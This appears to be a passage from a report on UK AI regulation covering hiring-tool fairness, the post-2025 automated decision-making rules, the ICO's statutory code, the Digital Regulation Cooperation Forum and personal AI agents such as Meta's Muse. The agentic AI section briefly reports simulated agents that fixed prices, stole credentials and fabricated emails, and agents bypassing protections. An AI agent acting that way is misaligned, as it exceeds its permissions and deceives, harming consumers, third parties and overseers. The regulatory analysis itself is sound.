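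Better engineering will not remove the conflict. If *s* is the share of a group that is suitable, the tool selects 0.8*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), or 0.1 + 0.7*s*, of that group, so the selection rates differ whenever *s* differs between the groups. The employer could avoid this only by passing suitable and unsuitable applicants at the same rate, which would make the tool useless. Even if the employer passed every suitable applicant in group B, it would have to pass 200 unsuitable ones to select 450 people from that group. It would then be passing 27% of the unsuitable applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A.

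Equal error rates also don't show that the tool is fair, because they depend on who counted as suitable. Suppose managers had under-rated people from group B, so that 100 of the 750 "unsuitable" applicants would do the job well. Suppose too that the tool passes 10% of those 100, the same rate as for the other 650. Group B then has 350 suitable applicants and the tool passes 210 of them, which is 60%, not 80%. The employer's test would never reveal this, because it treats the managers' ratings as correct.

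The guidance leads to further questions that the table cannot answer:

- How did the employer define "suitable", and does the measure work equally well for both groups?
- Do any features act as proxies for a protected characteristic?
- Would applicants expect the tool to use this information, and to weigh it this way? The ICO's example is that people expect recent experience to count for more than a job they held ten years ago.
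- How does the tool treat smaller subgroups, and individuals with unusual careers?
- Can a rejected applicant learn why and get the decision changed?
- Does the employer need an AI system for this at all?

Under equality law, the gap in selection rates could support a claim of indirect discrimination, and the employer might then have to justify the tool. Lowering the pass mark for group B could be unlawful discrimination against group A.

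### From Article 22 to the new rules

Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR also limited when the hiring tool could reject people by itself. It restricted decisions that were made solely by automated means and had legal or similarly significant effects. The ICO's *The impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR on fairness* gives housing benefit as an example of a legal effect, and a job offer or mortgage as examples of a similarly significant one. An organisation could automate such a decision only if this was necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. It then had to inform people, give them a way to obtain human intervention or challenge the decision, and check its systems regularly.

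The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" for decisions made from 5 February 2026. An employer no longer has to show that its hiring tool falls under one of three exceptions, and can rely on most lawful bases, including legitimate interests. It must still tell applicants about the decision, let them put their case, arrange for a person to intervene if they ask, and allow them to contest the result.

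Decisions that rely on special category data remain subject to tighter limits. Explicit consent is one way to meet them. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) gives another, available when the law requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest condition applies.

The ICO (2026) consulted from 31 March to 29 May on draft guidance about the new rules. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the draft treats human involvement as meaningful only if someone actively reviews the decision before it takes effect, rather than just signing it off. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) quotes a passage requiring that people receive "decision-specific information about the actual outcome" rather than a repeat of the privacy notice. An employer that rejects 1,275 people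 with the tool above would need to be able to explain what counted against each person in their application.

Supporters of the looser rule can point out that automation is often useful, that it can make decisions more consistent, and that the old exceptions fitted it badly. An employer with thousands of applications would have struggled to prove that automation was *necessary* for a contract, and consent means little when the alternative may be losing the chance of a job. Human review is also not always much protection. The ICO warned in 2023 that reviewers may trust a system too readily or add biases of their own, so a rule that encouraged companies to add a nominal reviewer may have achieved little.

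The objection to the new rule is that it shifts much of the work to the person affected. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of it as "a right of challenge with safeguards". But people can only challenge decisions they know about, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that they are often unaware that AI is affecting them. Individual challenges are also a poor way to find unfairness between groups. An applicant from group B might learn why the tool rejected her, but not that it selected 45% of one group and 27.5% of the other.

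The ICO's research on recruitment supports both sides. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, and Arnold & Porter add that several did not know or acknowledge that they were, and that candidates were not adequately told. This is a problem for a system that relies on candidates being told about automated decisions and challenging them. But all these conversations took place while the stricter Article 22 was still in force, so the old rule was evidently not protecting those candidates very well either. Whether employers recognise when they are making automated decisions, and whether the ICO checks, may matter more than which version of the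 rule applies.

### The statutory code

Edwards made his offer to ministers in January 2025. Local Government Lawyer reported that he agreed the ICO's commitments with the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, on 17 March, including a statutory code for public and private organisations. Regulations requiring the ICO to write the code came into force on 12 May 2026. The code must cover the use of personal data in developing and using AI and in automated decision-making, and include a part on children's data. The regulations put no new duties on businesses.

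The regulations do not define AI. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a minister's letter, this gives the ICO discretion as the technology changes. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because data protection law applies to personal data whatever software processes it.

The same summary calls the future code "non-binding", which is accurate in that a company will not break the law merely by departing from it, but the term could mislead. Arnold & Porter expect the code to have the same status as the ICO's existing codes on children's data and data sharing, which courts must take into account where relevant and the ICO must consider when it enforces the law. Neither duty applies to the 2023 guidance. In a dispute over a hiring tool, an employer could ask the court to give that guidance little weight, but the court would have to consider any relevant part of the code.

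An independent panel must consider the draft before it goes to Parliament, except on matters of national security. In the spring, law firms expected the code in 2026, but by August Arnold & Porter expected it to take effect in 2027. They also expected the final guidance on automated decisions that summer, but by mid-November the ICO had published neither.

### Which parts of the 2023 guidance still apply

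The ICO has marked the 2023 guidance as under review because of the 2025 Act. The Act left the basic duty of fairness in place, so most of the advice on bias and testing is still sound, apart from the technical errors.

| Guidance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fairness, bias and discrimination | Current advice, under review |
| Annex on the stages of an AI system | Current good practice, under review |
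| Chapter on Article 22 | Out of date for decisions made since 5 February 2026 |
| Separate guidance on automated decisions | Old version available as a PDF; replacement in draft |
| Statutory code | In preparation |

The new rules are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 chapter still matters to anyone disputing an earlier decision. For later decisions, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is the better guide, even though it is a draft, because it describes the law now in force.

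## Cooperation between the digital regulators

The white paper left each regulator with its own statute, so one AI product can fall under several laws that Parliament wrote for different purposes. Usually this only adds to the company's work, but sometimes the laws favour different outcomes. An early example from online advertising was Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to stop advertisers from using cookies to follow people between websites in its Chrome browser. The plan promised more privacy, but rival advertising firms depended on those cookies, while Google had plenty of data from its own services. A data protection regulator could have welcomed a plan that a competition regulator wanted to block. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) worked with the ICO before it accepted binding commitments from Google in 2022. Google has since dropped the plan.

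### A forum without powers

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, launched the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) on 1 July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined as a full member in April 2021. Rijo's *DRCF* (2026) describes the forum as having about 20 full-time staff and equal funding from the four regulators. Each autumn the forum asks businesses, academics and civil society where the rules overlap or conflict. The regulators' chief executives then agree a workplan for the spring, and an annual report reviews the results. The 2026/27 plan includes research on what consumers think about the risks of AI, but the four regulators still lead their own AI agendas, according to the DRCF's *Call for Input* for that project.

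The DRCF cannot direct its members or settle disputes between them, and it has no legal existence of its own. Its 2025 *Call for Views* on AI agents had to explain that anything submitted would count as information given to each of the four regulators.

In December 2021, a House of Lords committee proposed a statutory Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between members. The government rejected the proposal three months later, arguing, as Rijo reports, that such a body might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability". This worry was reasonable, because if a board had ordered the ICO to give way to the CMA and people's privacy had suffered, Parliament would have found it hard to decide which of them to hold responsible. But a year later the government published a white paper that depended on regulators coordinating with one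 another.

The DRCF is separate from the Regulators and AI Working Group, which the ICO chaired in 2023. That group allowed its 27 member authorities, many of which had little to do with digital markets, to share what they were learning about AI. The DRCF has fewer members, but it has its own staff and a yearly programme.

### Algorithm papers and an advice service

The DRCF published its first substantial work on AI, two papers, in April 2022. *The benefits and harms of algorithms* set out the four regulators' shared concerns, including transparency, fairness and competition. *Auditing algorithms* distinguished three kinds of audit. A governance audit checks whether an organisation followed suitable policies, an empirical audit compares a system's inputs with its outputs, and a technical audit examines the code and data. An empirical audit of the hiring tool in the previous section, for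 example, could reveal the gap in selection rates without access to the model. The paper also found few agreed standards for auditors. Neither paper created any duties. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO explains its strategic approach to AI* reports that in April 2024 the four regulators were still planning to share their approaches to auditing AI.

That month the DRCF opened the AI and Digital Hub, a year-long pilot for businesses with questions that involved more than one regulator. According to Computer Weekly, the government provided almost £2 million. Applicants needed an innovative AI or digital product with some wider benefit, and the DRCF (2024) specified that it had to fall within the remit of at least two of the four regulators. The developer of a financial app, for example, could submit one query through the DRCF's website and receive a single answer covering each regulator's rules.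 The DRCF's *AI and Digital Hub* page gave a target of eight weeks, depending on the complexity of the question and the number of regulators involved.

The advice was informal and not binding. Under the DRCF's *Conditions for Participation*, firms remained responsible for complying with the law, so a firm could follow the advice and still be in breach. The advice came from the regulators that enforce the law, as the ICO had wanted in 2023, but it gave firms only part of the assurance they were looking for.

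Whittaker, in *Cross-regulatory innovation support for AI*, counts 30 applications to the pilot, of which nine received full responses and 11 received partial help. The others failed the entry criteria or did not provide enough information or engage enough. Dividing the whole budget among the 20 firms helped gives just under £100,000 each, but this overstates the cost of the advice because the money also paid for setting up the service. The DRCF also published eight anonymised case studies that other firms could use. Even so, the pilot largely confirmed the ICO's 2023 warning to ministers that a slow, intensive scheme would reach few businesses.

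The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), its own review of the pilot, was positive about the model but proposed to reach more firms by working on themes. A Thematic Innovation Hub followed, with a first series on AI agents. Participants, including the software company Salesforce, told the DRCF that privacy rules could take a long time to navigate, and that small firms and sole traders especially needed clearer guidance. This format can reach more firms at once, but they are unlikely to learn from a group discussion whether their own products are lawful.

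### Personal AI agents reach the market

A personal AI agent acts for a consumer across other companies' services, for instance by booking a trip or paying a bill, which makes it a harder case for separate regulators than a chatbot that only answers questions. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) examined the problem before such products were widely available. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) highlights the paper's examples of agents that, in simulations, fixed prices, stole other users' credentials and fabricated emails. Price-fixing is a matter for the CMA and stolen credentials are largely a matter for the ICO, so a single agent could involve both regulators.

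The paper also ranked systems by autonomy, from a "tool" through an "assistant" and an "operator" to a "collaborator" and an "autonomous actor". The law firm Ashurst considers this useful because more autonomous systems raise more regulatory questions. Software that summarises a document raises far fewer than an operator that files expense claims and triggers payments. The DRCF regarded the top two levels as largely theoretical. That view already looks dated, because reports of agents bypassing protections had led to ICO enquiries by October.

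On 30 October the four DRCF regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement explaining how existing law applies to personal AI agents, what work each regulator had under way and how they would continue to collaborate. They offered no exemption for new technology, so a company that provides an agent to consumers has to comply with the same laws as any other business.

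On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI, setting out what the regulators expected of firms bringing AI agents to market, including that firms talk to them "early and openly". Some had done so, but Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The phrase "across the relevant regulators" suggests that some firms may have approached one regulator but not the others.

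A firm that approaches the digital regulators late has often broken no rule. Consumer law does not require a company to get the CMA's approval for a new product. Data protection law requires a company to consult the ICO in advance only if the company's own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. The FCA is in a stronger position, because offering a regulated financial service without authorisation is unlawful.

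Eight days after the letter, Meta launched its agent, Muse, in Britain. The CMA, the ICO and the FCA all published their expectations that day, and together these give firms fairly specific instructions:

- The CMA (2026) wants an agent to work the way its marketing suggests. Suppliers should explain its risks at sign-up and again when the user is deciding how much access or autonomy to allow, and the terms should hold no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.
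- In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Paul Arnold said that both users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The second group matters because an agent with access to someone's inbox also reads messages from people who never signed up.
- The FCA told technology companies to work out whether they need authorisation. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it.

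Meta had told the CMA of its plans several weeks before the launch. After discussions, Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers, according to the CMA. It also agreed to a monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO. It is useful to get these results before or at launch, when changes are easiest to make. But the ICO's scheme is voluntary, and the CMA will still have to check how Muse behaves in practice.

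### An illustration: an agent that applies for a loan

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to find her a £5,000 loan. The agent reads her email to learn her income and debts, compares lenders and applies to one. The table shows roughly how the regulators divide responsibility.

| Step | Main regulator and question | Other regulators with an interest |
|---|---|---|
| She signs up | CMA: are the claims and terms clear and fair? | ICO: does she know how the company will use her data? |
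| The agent reads her email | ICO: does it use only the data it needs, and use it fairly? | CMA: can she easily limit its access? |
| It compares loans | FCA: is the company acting as a credit broker or giving financial advice? | CMA: is the ranking misleading? Ofcom: does the agent count as a search service? |
| It applies for a loan | FCA: is the company authorised to arrange borrowing? | ICO: is the information it sends accurate? |
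| The lender decides | FCA: did the lender check that she can afford the loan? | ICO: was the decision automated? Equality and Human Rights Commission: was it discriminatory? |

The tension is clearest in the second step. Her inbox holds payslips, but it might also hold a hospital letter about an operation that will keep her off work for months. Data protection law requires the company to use no more data than it needs and restricts the use of health information especially tightly. If the company is also an FCA-authorised firm, the Consumer Duty requires it to avoid causing her foreseeable harm, and the letter is highly relevant to whether she can repay. The company can meet both requirements by asking her whether she expects her income to change, instead of searching her medical correspondence. But a team that designed the agent with only one regulator in mind might well miss this.

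The regulators' remits also overlap on permission. If a customer presses a single button to let an AI agent "handle everything", the company may want to treat that as consent to use her data, an informed choice under consumer law and authority to apply for credit. Each law has its own test, so the click could be enough for one purpose but not another.

Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's AI agent, what the agent has permission to do and how the customer can get help. If a lender's system automatically refuses a customer's loan application and only her agent reads the notice, she may not know there is a decision to contest.

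Suppose the agent takes her income from an old payslip and gets her a loan she cannot afford. The ICO can investigate the inaccurate data but cannot award her compensation. The CMA can act against unfair terms but does not resolve individual disputes. The Financial Ombudsman Service can order the lender to compensate her if the lender was at fault, and possibly the agent's company if the FCA regulates what it did. The DRCF members have set up a shared online form where she can describe what happened without having to work out which regulator is responsible. Her report will help the regulators spot patterns, but she cannot use the form to get her money back.

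### The limits of coordination

The regulators can manage most of the overlaps in this example by talking to each other, which probably helps small firms most. They can agree on what a clear permission screen looks like, avoid asking a company for the same information twice and give the public consistent advice, as the CMA and ICO did with joint tips when Muse launched.

Cooperation does not give the regulators new legal powers. Parliament decides which activities need FCA authorisation, so if an AI agent carries out none of them, the four regulators cannot require it to have a licence, even if they all agree that it is dangerous. If two regulators could not agree on what their laws required, a company would have to wait for a court or Parliament to decide.

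The DRCF is also limited by its membership. It does not include the Equality and Human Rights Commission, although discrimination is one of the main worries about automated lending. In January 2026 Kendall and Kyle asked 19 regulators for a separate AI plan each, and at least 15 are outside the forum. Public services are another gap. If the woman asked her agent to claim housing benefit instead of a loan, the ICO would still oversee the use of her data, but the FCA would have little to do with it. Loosemore knew of no senior figure in government who had published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens, and warned that technology companies would set the norms if ministers waited.

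In 2024 the ICO's view, quoted in Privacy Laws & Business, was that AI's risks called for "appropriate resourcing of existing UK regulators" rather than extensive new legislation. More money would help with research and joint advice, but it would not give anyone the authority to settle disputes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new AI regulator, but smaller changes could deal with some of these problems. Parliament could revive the Lords committee's idea of a body that resolves conflicts, or require companies to notify all the relevant regulators before launching a personal agent. The CMA expects similar products to arrive in Britain in the coming months, and companies that don't need the FCA's authorisation can largely choose how much warning to give.
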